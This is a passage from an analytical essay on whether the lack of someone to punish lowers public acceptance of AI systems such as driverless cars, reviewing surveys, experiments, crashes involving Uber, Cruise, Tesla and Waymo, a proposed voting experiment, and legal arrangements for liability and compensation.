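People may not want self-driving cars back on the road even after a prosecutor charges the backup driver, and they may accept the cars after a crash for which nobody goes to court. To find out whether a missing culprit lowers acceptance, researchers would have to measure support for equally safe systems that differ only in whom, if anyone, a court could punish.

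Studies have hardly ever asked about both punishment and acceptance. Shariff and colleagues did not ask about punishment, and most of the blame experiments did not ask about acceptance. The mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* divided fault between a victim, a user and the AI's deployer, which is a different task from deciding whether to permit the AI. The remaining evidence is one large survey about accountability, a few experiments that varied something close to accountability, and the public record of real crashes.

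### Accountability across 100 uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 people, chosen to resemble the American population, about 100 uses of AI. Each person saw 12 uses, either all personal (such as having a romantic relationship with a robot) or all organisational (such as letting AI determine criminal sentences). For each use, participants ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. About 70 people rated each use.

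The researchers averaged the answers for each use and tested how well the shares of people ticking each of the five descriptions predicted the use's acceptability. Each number in the table is the predicted change in acceptability if the share ticking that description rose from 0% to 100% and the other four stayed the same.

| Description | 40 organisational uses | 40 personal uses |
|---|---|---|
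| Risky | −1.64 | −1.04 |
| Creates benefit | 1.05 (not significant) | 2.72 |
| Dishonest | −2.27 | −1.16 |
| Unnatural | −2.62 | −1.59 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.99 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The other 20 uses concerned how people treat AI systems, and there the figure for accountability was −0.81, also not significant.

People found organisational uses less acceptable when they thought those uses reduced accountability, but the effect was modest. If 60% of people thought that one use reduced accountability and 20% thought so of another, the first would score about 0.4 points lower on the seven-point scale. Each of the other three objections had a larger coefficient. Personal uses showed no detectable effect, perhaps because people who take an AI's advice about their own lives mostly risk harming themselves. The use that people most often said reduced accountability, at 81%, was justifying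 personal decisions by citing AI advice, where the user is the one avoiding accountability and no death is involved.

This is the most direct evidence available that accountability and acceptance go together, but it doesn't show what participants meant by accountability. Someone who ticked "reduces accountability" for AI sentencing might have meant that nobody would explain the sentence, that a prisoner could not appeal, that a judge could hide behind the software or that nobody would be punished for a mistake. Someone who wanted only a right of appeal would affect the coefficient in the same way as someone who wanted an official jailed.

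The uses also differed in much more than accountability. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the least acceptable use, at 1.31. Of the people who rated it, 64% thought it reduced accountability, but 94% thought it risky and only 8% saw a benefit. Across all 100 uses, the share who ticked "risky" and the share who ticked "reduces accountability" were correlated at 0.49. The analysis adjusts for the share who ticked "risky", but that share doesn't measure how bad the risk is. It could be 90% for two uses even if one threatens a few bank accounts and the other threatens a city. The analysis could then attribute some of the dislike of the deadlier use to reduced accountability.

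People may also tick unflattering descriptions of anything they already dislike. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by giving equal weight to the ticks of people who found a use acceptable and those who found it unacceptable. The five descriptions then predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, down from 91.4%. That is still a lot, so the ticks probably reflect more than people's likes and dislikes. But the check covers all five descriptions together, and accountability was already one of the weaker predictors.

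### Experiments that come close

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one feature of a system at a time. In December 2024, a team from the University of Michigan and Michigan State University asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary medical visits that involved AI. Each person evaluated 12 visits, which varied in six features. Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that accuracy mattered most. When the AI performed at least as well as medical specialists, the probability of choosing the visit rose by up to 32.5%. A clinician's presence raised it by 18.4%. Respondents also preferred AI that had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, certification from the Mayo Clinic or validation by a local hospital.

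None of the features that Wadley names concerned liability or punishment. Patients might value a clinician partly as someone to hold responsible, but a clinician can also catch the AI's mistakes, explain the diagnosis and notice that the patient is frightened. A further experiment could separate these reasons by comparing visits with a clinician who checks the AI's work but bears no legal responsibility for it, and visits with a clinician who signs the diagnosis and answers for it in court without checking anything. If patients valued the signature even without the checking, that would be good evidence that they want a culprit. It would also be worrying, because hospitals could then win patients over by employing clinicians as moral crumple zones, there only to take the blame. Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the study, warns that clinicians won't always have the time or skill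 to oversee the AI.

A British experiment came closer to varying accountability itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed answers from 1,198 people who read about three public services: tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, humans did the work. In others, AI did it with clear advantages. The rest described those advantages but added a warning that the government would become dependent on AI, that nobody could see how the AI reached its decisions, or that people might not be able to challenge those decisions fully.

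AI with benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but the warning about challenging decisions lowered it to below 3.21. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 when humans did the work to about 4.5 when AI did it with no warning, and to 5.36 with this warning. After each of the three warnings, about two-thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

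People who learn that they can't challenge an AI's decisions therefore become much less willing to accept it. But the other two warnings had about the same effect, and both raised the feeling of losing control to 5.43. The results don't show that accountability is especially important. No group read a warning about an unrelated drawback, such as cost, so perhaps any bad news would have had a similar effect. A right to challenge a decision is also a way to get it corrected, and a mother who gets her benefits restored on appeal may not care what happens to the official who bought the software.

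*Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles* (Peng Liu, Manqing Du and Tingting Li, 2021) did vary who was held liable for a death. The researchers described a crash much like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg to 1,524 people, who said how they would divide liability between the driver and the manufacturer. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of five outcomes, from full liability for the driver to full liability for the manufacturer. People whose outcome differed from the one they preferred reacted more negatively, including by trusting automated vehicles less and being less inclined to buy one. The effect was worse when the outcome put too much liability on the driver than when it put too much on the manufacturer.

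This is some evidence that the legal aftermath of a crash can change what people think of the technology. It also counts against the idea that people will accept any culprit, since they reacted badly when the law picked one they thought was wrong. However, somebody was liable in all five outcomes, so the experiment did not test a missing culprit, and liability need not involve punishment. The size of the mismatch was also only partly random, because it depended on what people preferred. Someone who wanted the driver to bear all the liability could end up four steps from that preference, while someone who wanted an even split could be at most two steps away. People with extreme opinions were therefore more common among those with the largest mismatches.

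### Three crashes with someone to punish

Unlike the experiments, real crashes involve an actual victim, an angry public and officials who can take the cars off the road. But many factors differ from one crash to the next, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The order of events still rules out some possible causes, because a punishment in 2023 can't explain a decision made in 2018.

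An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, and its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. They blamed Vasquez's inattention and sharply criticised Uber's approach to safety. Prosecutors said in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of probation.

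Uber stopped its tests almost at once, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test eight days after Herzberg died. Nobody could have known by then whether anyone would stand trial. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, three months before prosecutors cleared the company and almost five years before Vasquez's conviction. Acceptance by officials therefore fell and partly recovered before anyone was punished. Nothing in these dates suggests that anyone was waiting for a culprit, though officials may have expected a prosecution all along, and convicting Uber might have calmed the public more than convicting Vasquez.

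A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 ruined Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that competed with Uber. A car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, and the human driver fled. The taxi braked hard but ran over her, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise kept carrying passengers for another three weeks. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which it learned of from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to inform officials by showing them a video of the crash rather than describing it, and that poor internet connections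 had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

Cruise was penalized later, in 2024, when it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $112,500 to California's utilities commission and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing commercial reasons, but the service had never recovered.

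If people mainly needed someone to punish, Cruise should have been one of the easier cases for regaining acceptance. There was a hit-and-run driver to hunt for, and the authorities punished the company, which had misled officials, but the taxis did not return. Concealment fits the timing better, since the state acted after it learned what Cruise had left out. But the omitted fact, the dragging, was also the most dangerous thing Cruise's car had done. An official who learned of it on 13 October had new reasons both to distrust the company and to fear the car, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

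*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest example of a jury punishing a company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay alert. When McGee reached for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

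These jurors had an obvious human culprit and still wanted to punish Tesla, contrary to Awad and Levine's prediction that juries would be lenient with manufacturers when a human and a machine both failed. Concealment may have contributed, since the plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding crash data that their own expert later recovered. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately.

The verdict is less informative about acceptance. By October 2025, reported deaths in crashes involving Autopilot had reached 65, and Tesla was still selling the system. The public may accept Autopilot because there is always a driver to blame, as defenders of the retribution gap would predict. But owners also choose Autopilot for themselves and can switch it off, and a state can't take it off the road by suspending a taxi permit. To show that the verdict affected support for Autopilot, researchers would need to have measured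 that support shortly before and after the verdict.

### Waymo and the death that has not happened

Waymo should be the best test, because its cars have nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's count, they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

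Most serious Waymo crashes begin with somebody else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, someone ran into it from a different direction. In two, nobody hit the Waymo, and the remaining four were mixed or unclear.

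By August 2026, Westword had counted three fatal collisions involving driverless Waymos, and nobody had found a Waymo at fault in any of them. In the first, in San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, as NBC Bay Area reported. In the second, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. In the third, a driver in Dallas hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. That driver stopped and cooperated with the police, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. These crashes are even less useful as a test of whether a missing culprit lowers acceptance because a human driver or rider started each one, so anyone looking for a culprit could look at a person first.

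In The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, an interviewer asks Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot if robotaxis reduced deaths overall. "I think that society will," she answers, adding that the company plans for "when" rather than "whether" one of its cars kills someone. She has an obvious interest in being right, and her prediction is still untested.

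Many people still ride in robotaxis even though there is no driver to prosecute. Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in late 2025, according to heise online's *Criticism of Waymo for running over a cat*, and more than half a million a year later, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Part of that growth came from opening in more cities. Ridership doesn't show whether passengers' neighbours would vote to keep the cars.

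### What set off the anger

In October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a nine-year-old cat well known in the neighbourhood. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes the outcry and calls for tighter regulation that followed. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, wanted to let local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate.

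KitKat's death led to a proposed referendum, although human drivers often kill cats without prompting one. This incident best fits the missing-culprit explanation, because a human driver could have apologised in person and would have been the natural target for people's anger. But KitKat was also unusually well loved, driverless cars were still new, and many San Franciscans already resented technology companies. All of these would have made people angrier than they would be at an ordinary driver who killed an ordinary cat. There was also little to punish, since few people want a driver jailed for accidentally killing a cat.

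Three months later, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it reached the child, who reported minor injuries. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that Waymo told the federal regulator the same day. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also opened an inquiry. The injuries in the Cruise crash were more serious, because the car dragged a woman along the road. Waymo might have kept its permits even if it had reported its crash a week late, so comparing the two cases doesn't show that honesty saved it.

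Tesla's case weighs against the idea that the public punishes companies for secrecy. Tesla has kept operating its robotaxis even though, according to Understanding AI, it redacts nearly all the important details from the crash reports it files on them, including the account of what happened. The authorities may have treated Cruise more harshly because it misled investigators, whereas Tesla withheld details from the public. It could also be that Tesla's much smaller service had not yet hurt anyone badly enough for people to ask what was in the reports.

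Waymo's worst setback involved no victim. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint about "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in every other city.

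Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and Sataua reports that the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had made corrections. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle these zones safely. The state has not asked for anyone to be punished. Dismissing an executive might help if a missing culprit were the obstacle, but these terms require a working fix.

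| Incident | Harm | Who faced punishment | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | The backup driver, five years later | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | The company, for misreporting | California suspended driverless permits after 22 days |
| Tesla, 2019 | One death, one serious injury | The company, through punitive damages | Tesla went on selling Autopilot |
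| Waymo, 2025 | One cat | Nobody | Waymo kept its permits |
| Waymo, November 2026 | None | Nobody | California barred freeway driving after 6 days |

No single explanation fits all five rows. Severe harm came before two of the three suspensions, but the third followed no harm, and Tesla's crash led to no suspension. Concealment seems to have made things much worse for Cruise but played no obvious part in Waymo's freeway ban. A missing culprit is the weakest explanation, because Uber and Cruise, whose services suffered most, both had someone the law could punish and eventually did. In all three suspensions, officials had a new reason to think the cars would endanger someone else.

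That pattern favours safety over retribution as the explanation, though five famous incidents are a poor sample. Officials made these decisions, and they have to give reasons that will survive a legal challenge. The DMV cannot suspend a permit on the ground that the public has nobody to punish, so a governor or regulator who felt that pressure would probably still write about safety. The table also lacks the most important case, in which a driverless car kills someone through its own error and nobody at the company has done wrong or hidden anything.

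### An experiment that would decide the matter

Before that death occurs, researchers could ask people to vote on whether their city should permit a driverless service, and vary two facts about the service.

The first fact would be the number of lives saved. Every participant would read that human drivers in the city kill 100 people a year, and that driverless cars would kill 90, 60 or 30, depending on the participant's group. The second would be whom a court punishes after every fatal crash involving a driverless car. Four groups would each read a different answer: the employee monitoring the car (the nearest thing to a driver), the executive who approved it, the company, or nobody. A fifth group would read nothing about punishment.

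Everything else would have to stay the same. Each bereaved family would receive the same payment within the same few months. Engineers would find the fault and correct it across the whole fleet, whether or not a court punished anyone. Without these details, people who read that nobody would be punished might assume that families would get nothing or that the fault would remain, and vote against the cars for those reasons.

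Participants might also suspect that a company with no fear of punishment would grow careless. The description should therefore state that an independent regulator had checked the death figures and that the figures already accounted for the company's incentives. After the vote, researchers should ask participants how many deaths they expected. If the "nobody" group expected more, the experiment would again have measured fear of crashes.

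The number of participants depends on how small an effect is worth finding. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. Each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With d = 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, or about 390 people in each group.

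When a vote is close to even, its standard deviation is about 0.5, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points. For example, 55% might vote in favour if a court punishes the company, and 45% if it punishes nobody. Many referendums are decided by smaller margins, but to detect a difference of 5 points, each group would need four times as many people, or about 1,570.

Five groups of 392 would require 1,960 people. If researchers compared the "nobody" group with each of the three groups that had a culprit, they would need a stricter test to avoid false positives, which raises the number to about 520 per group and 2,600 in all. The three death figures would not require more people if researchers averaged the results across them, but testing whether a missing culprit matters less when the cars save more lives would take a much larger sample. Wuttke and colleagues paid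 participants 90 pence each for a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. At that rate, 2,600 people would cost £2,340, so expense is unlikely to be the reason nobody has run this study.

The results would also give an estimate of r, the extra weight of an unpunished death in the safety margin model. In that model, a person who knows that a court will punish someone for every AI-caused death accepts up to H × (1 + r(1 − p)) of them. If courts punish nobody, the limit is that number divided by 1 + r. The ratio of the first limit to the second is 1 + r, so researchers can calculate r without knowing p, how often people think courts punish human drivers. Suppose half of voters would permit the cars at up to 80 deaths a year when a court punishes the company, but only at up to 64 when it punishes nobody. The ratio is 1.25, so r is 0.25, and an unpunished death weighs a quarter more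 than a punished one. If people also give AI-caused deaths extra weight out of fear, the true r would be somewhat higher.

If the group that read nothing about punishment voted like the "nobody" group, and both were less favourable than the "company" group, people would probably be assuming that nobody will answer for a driverless crash, and that assumption would already be reducing support for the cars. If it voted like the "company" group, and only the "nobody" group was less favourable, people would care about a missing culprit only once somebody pointed it out, though campaigners could still exploit that. If all the groups voted alike, in a sample large enough to rule out a gap of 5 points, it would be hard to still believe that the lack of a culprit keeps safer cars off the road.

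A low vote in the "employee" group would be harder to interpret, because people might reject the cars to avoid punishing a blameless worker. Researchers could run the experiment twice, once with a crash that nobody could have foreseen and once with a defect that the company knew about and hid. If the lack of punishment reduced votes for the cars only in the hidden-defect version, Danaher's gap would not be the cause.

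A vote in a survey has no consequences for the voter, and people who read one page about an imaginary city may not feel what they would feel after a death in their own city. The best place to repeat the experiment would be a city about to decide whether to admit driverless cars, with residents who expect to share the road with them.

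## Legal arrangements that might answer the demand

Lawmakers have had to act without the results of such an experiment. Some of the arrangements they have adopted, or that scholars have recommended, give the public someone or something to punish. Others compensate the victims, or explain or acknowledge the death, without imposing punishment.

We can compare these arrangements by asking whether people would accept the target, whether the arrangement rewards safety, whether it is fair to whoever bears the penalty, and whether it could keep safer AI out of use. An arrangement can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. If a court jailed an engineer chosen by lot after every fatal driverless crash, some people might be satisfied, but engineers would gain nothing by being careful, and many would leave the industry.

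### Punishing the AI itself

Gabriel Hallevy, a lawyer, is the best-known advocate of convicting machines. He proposed three models in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In the first, the law convicts a person who uses the AI as an innocent tool, as it would convict someone who sent a small child to steal. In the second, it convicts a programmer or user who intended no crime but should have foreseen it as a natural result of what they did. In the third, direct liability, it convicts the AI itself if the AI meets every element of the offence, including mental elements such as knowledge. Only direct liability gives the public a new target for punishment, because the other two models require a person at fault.

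But Hallevy rejects both retribution and deterrence as reasons to punish an AI, because it cannot suffer, according to Law and the Multiverse's *Age of Ultron, Part 2*. He supports making it learn, reprogramming it or shutting it down. A regulator can order a company to do any of these without a trial, so a conviction would add only public condemnation. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy concedes that machines should perhaps face no criminal liability, "at least yet". He calls such liability an "odd consequence" of existing definitions of crime, which legislatures could change.

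Mulligan designs punishment for the victim's benefit. A robot can't recognise its wrong in a way that people would value, so she wants an authority or the public to recognise it formally. She suggests that the most satisfying outcome might be noxal surrender, an early medieval practice in which the owner of an animal or object that had caused a death gave it to the victim's family to keep or destroy.

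Taking a robot from its owner would often punish the wrong person. Critics object that American forfeiture laws take property from innocent owners. Mulligan replies that an autonomous robot, like a dangerous dog, is itself the cause of the harm. That may explain why a victim would want the robot, but an owner whose self-driving car killed a cyclist would still lose the car through no fault of her own. Mulligan suggests insurance against such losses and, if a robot is very expensive or hard to replace, an order to examine its code instead of taking it.

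English law once had a milder version. A coroner's jury could declare that an object had caused a death and set its value, and the owner usually paid that sum, called a deodand, instead of giving up the object. In the 1840s, juries set some very large deodands on railway engines, so a law that nominally punished the machine became a way to punish the company. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, in the same year, gave bereaved families a right to claim compensation for a wrongful death.

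An essay in The Gradient proposes making future military robots more fitting targets for punishment by giving them "machine guilt", an internal state that registers an action as wrong and makes the robot revise its judgments. Destroying such a robot would cause it no pain, but could still express condemnation. As evidence that people would hold robots accountable, the essay cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Every player found more than the seven items required, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. About 65% of the players held Robovie at least partly accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable.

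A disputed score is much less serious than a death, and people can hold a robot accountable without wanting a court to destroy it. The author also concedes that engineers could design the robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Punishing such a robot would add nothing to safety.

A more practical objection is that companies would shift their own responsibility onto an AI, a worry that Ungless and colleagues attribute to Joanna Bryson and two co-authors. To convict or fine an AI, a court would probably have to treat it as a legal person with its own duties, as it does a corporation. A company could then give the AI risky work and very little money.

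A group of states did something similar when they set up the International Tin Council, which ran up large debts while trying to control the price of tin. After it became insolvent in 1985, its creditors could not make the states pay through the English courts, because the debts belonged to the Council. If a driverless car had $50,000 in its own account, the victims of one serious crash could be in the same position.

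Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, think that convicting an AI could make legal sense, deter developers and express condemnation. They still reject the idea because people might trust machines too much or attack them more often if the state treated them as accountable, and machines that began with only legal duties might gradually acquire rights.

Lawmakers have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI legal personhood. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts protested. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Granting it would be a large legal change, and it might not satisfy the public, since Eng and Yam found that punishing machines does not reliably restore a sense of justice.

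### A person who answers for the machine

Abbott and Sarch would rather punish a human. They address what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which an AI does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no identifiable person is culpable. They propose that every such AI have a "Responsible Person" who answers for it.

The law could require companies and users to register in advance the person who would answer for an AI, much as it requires drivers to have a licence. But even a simple AI might cause serious harm, so the register might have to cover almost every system. Abbott and Sarch therefore suggest a default rule under which the manufacturer or supplier would answer for a commercial product. For other systems, the owner would answer, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer.

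What the Responsible Person can be guilty of matters even more. In the version Abbott and Sarch find attractive, the person has legal duties to supervise the AI and can be convicted only for neglecting them. This is fair, but it leaves nobody to punish when the person fulfilled those duties and the AI still killed someone. Under a stricter version, the person would be convicted whatever they had done. There would always be someone to punish, but blameless people would be punished too, and Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about this. They would consider it only as a last resort, for unusually dangerous activities. Driverless cars may soon be the opposite, since it could become unreasonable not to use them once they are safer than human drivers.

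The stricter version could also keep safer cars off the road by making the job of Responsible Person hard to fill. In the hypothetical city, that person would face 40 convictions a year, and few competent people would take the job if each could mean prison. If each meant only a fine, the company could easily fill the job by raising the salary to cover the fines, but the public might notice that the person had lost nothing.

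A company could also appoint a junior employee to take the blame. Abbott and Sarch call this the "fall guy" problem and would require the person to be an executive. American financial regulators already require top executives to vouch for certain company filings.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a narrower target. A company responsible for self-driving vehicles commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety. Withholding safety information that the law requires can also be an offence. An aggravated offence applies if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers and a person the company has nominated can also be individually liable. TaxiPoint reports that British minister Simon Lightwood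 called these rules a "duty of candour".

In its account of the crash, Cruise left out the fact that its taxi had dragged a woman along the road, which is the kind of conduct the basic offence targets. The aggravated offence would probably not apply to her injuries, because the company had not yet concealed anything when the taxi hit her. It could apply if the company hid the dragging and another of its cars later dragged someone else.

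People would probably accept the punishment of an executive who hid a danger. Making this an offence also encourages honesty, and it should not deter careful companies from operating, because they can avoid committing it by telling the truth. But a company can't disclose a fault it never discovered, and might be tempted not to look. Regulators therefore need to require tests as well as honesty about the results. When an honest company's car kills someone through an unforeseeable error, the offence rightly gives the public nobody to punish.

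Parliament left ministers to bring these provisions into force later. The government's timetable puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

### The overseer who is there to take the blame

After a fatal accident involving an AI system, the human overseer is often the easiest person to convict but may have had the least power to prevent the death. This problem is called the moral crumple zone. Rafaela Vasquez's conviction after the Uber crash had some basis, but it did not fix the car's software.

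A law that required a human to be responsible for every driverless car could make this worse. A company might pay one remote worker to watch 20 cars. If the worker looked at each in turn for three seconds, each car would go unwatched for 57 seconds of every minute. After a crash, the company could direct prosecutors to the worker, whose monitoring would have made passengers hardly any safer.

The British Act, by contrast, protects a "user-in-charge" from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. A user-in-charge is someone who is inside an authorised vehicle and could take control while an authorised feature is driving. The immunity covers matters such as signals and lights but not the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge could still face prosecution. It also has exceptions, mainly for people who fail to take over in the time allowed after the car signals them to.

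Two limits on the immunity could still leave an overseer exposed. A user who relies on it must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the main exceptions do not apply, which might be difficult without the car's records. The immunity also covers only vehicles that the government has authorised for self-driving, so it would not have helped a test driver in Vasquez's position.

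The public may not mind if the driver can no longer be punished. In the liability experiment by Peng Liu, Manqing Du and Tingting Li, people reacted worse when the law put too much liability on the driver than when it put too much on the manufacturer. According to official notes on the Act, the licensed companies take on liability for the driving, which is roughly the change those participants would tolerate more easily.

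### Punishing the company

People readily blame the company after a fully driverless car crashes, and courts already know how to punish companies. A fine can rise with the seriousness of the wrong and leave the service running. But people may see it as a business expense, as many saw the bank fines after 2008. A regulator could make a fine more like punishment by publishing what the company did wrong and requiring senior executives to answer for it in public.

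Fines and damages can also put a safer driverless service at a disadvantage. California requires ordinary drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for one person's death. If insurers paid that amount for each of the hypothetical city's 100 deaths caused by human drivers, the total would be $3 million a year. If courts made the driverless company pay $5 million for each of its 40 deaths, it would owe $200 million, about 67 times as much. Many drivers carry more insurance than the minimum, so the real difference would be smaller, but a large added fine would increase it.

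Punitive damages reward safety if jurors base them on how the company behaved. But most participants in Baron and Ritov's experiments set the same penalty even when a higher one would drive a useful product off the market. The danger grows when many juries punish the same fault. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* awarded $200 million in punitive damages for one crash. If 40 juries a year awarded the same amount against the city's driverless company, it would owe $8 billion a year, or a dollar for every mile its cars travelled. A legislature could prevent this by allowing punitive damages only for concealment or recklessness, and by capping the total for any one fault.

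Losing a licence is the most visible penalty but also the one most likely to lead to deaths, so milder options matter. Under the British Act, the government can suspend a vehicle's authorisation, with a faster procedure for urgent cases, or use milder measures such as compliance notices and monetary penalties. Officials can therefore respond to a small fault without removing every car from the road.

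California's rules are similarly graduated. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine, but the company must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permit. The freeway order against Waymo was a restriction of this narrower sort. It kept the cars off the roads where officials saw a danger and let them drive elsewhere. A notice gives the public a record of wrongdoing but little punishment.

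Licensing rules can also require a safety margin before anyone dies. Shakespeare Martineau, a law firm, quotes the British Act's requirement that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The average for all drivers includes drunk, reckless and exhausted ones, so a system could be safer than average and still fail this test. Suppose that careful and competent drivers would kill 50 people a year in the hypothetical city, while its actual drivers kill 100. A system that killed 60 could fail even though it would save 40 lives. Although this standard is unrelated to punishment, it could delay safer cars more than the lack of someone to punish would.

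### Paying victims without finding fault

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over vaccine injuries led several American manufacturers to stop making vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which uses a tax on vaccines to pay people injured by them, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Abbott and Sarch suggest a similar fund for AI, paid for by owners, developers or users. They also mention the American nuclear industry's pooled fund, which pays victims of an accident regardless of who caused it.

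Such a fund protects the supply of a useful product. It does less to reward safety if every company pays the same tax per mile, because a careful company then subsidises a careless one. The legislature could fix this by basing each company's rate on its crash record.

Britain already combines quick payment with an incentive for safety. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that, since April 2021, insurers have been directly liable for people's losses when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, victims do not have to prove fault, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the company behind the vehicle. People therefore get paid without waiting for the insurer and the company to settle who bears the loss.

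The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI more broadly. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can sometimes presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. Courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive narrows the gap that Matthias identified, at least for compensation, since a manufacturer may have to pay for behaviour that nobody intended, but it does not provide for punishment.

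There is little evidence that compensation reduces the wish to punish. In Mulligan's story, the pedestrian whom a charity pays in full still resents the driver who walks away. New Zealand provides a partial test, because it has compensated accidental injuries without proof of fault since the 1970s. In *Accountability sought by patients following adverse events from medical care* (2006), Marie Bismark and colleagues studied patients there who had complained after an injury from medical care. More of them wanted changes to protect future patients, or an explanation or apology, than wanted the doctor punished. The study can't show whether no-fault compensation had made them less punitive, since patients who complain may have been different to begin with. But it suggests that many injured people want something other than money or punishment.

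### Explanation and apology

For decades, aviation has kept explaining accidents separate from punishing people for them. Under international rules, air accident investigations exist only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. American law goes further by keeping the safety board's official reports out of trials for damages. People involved in an accident therefore have less reason to hide what they know. The British Act takes a similar approach to automated vehicles by providing for inspectors to investigate incidents.

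This arrangement suits AI especially well because a company can correct a whole fleet once it knows the cause of one death. It is also fair, as long as prosecutors can still investigate separately when there are signs of a crime. Otherwise, if the rule protected every document a company gave to the safety investigators, the company could hide evidence by handing it to them.

An explanation will not always calm people, since average blame rose with knowledge of the crash in the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues. But an investigation can at least direct anger at someone who did wrong. Mulligan also cites research in which victims who told their stories in court felt better about the outcome of their cases, even though they were less likely to receive as much money. A public hearing where the family speaks and the company answers questions might provide some of the same benefit without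 a prosecution.

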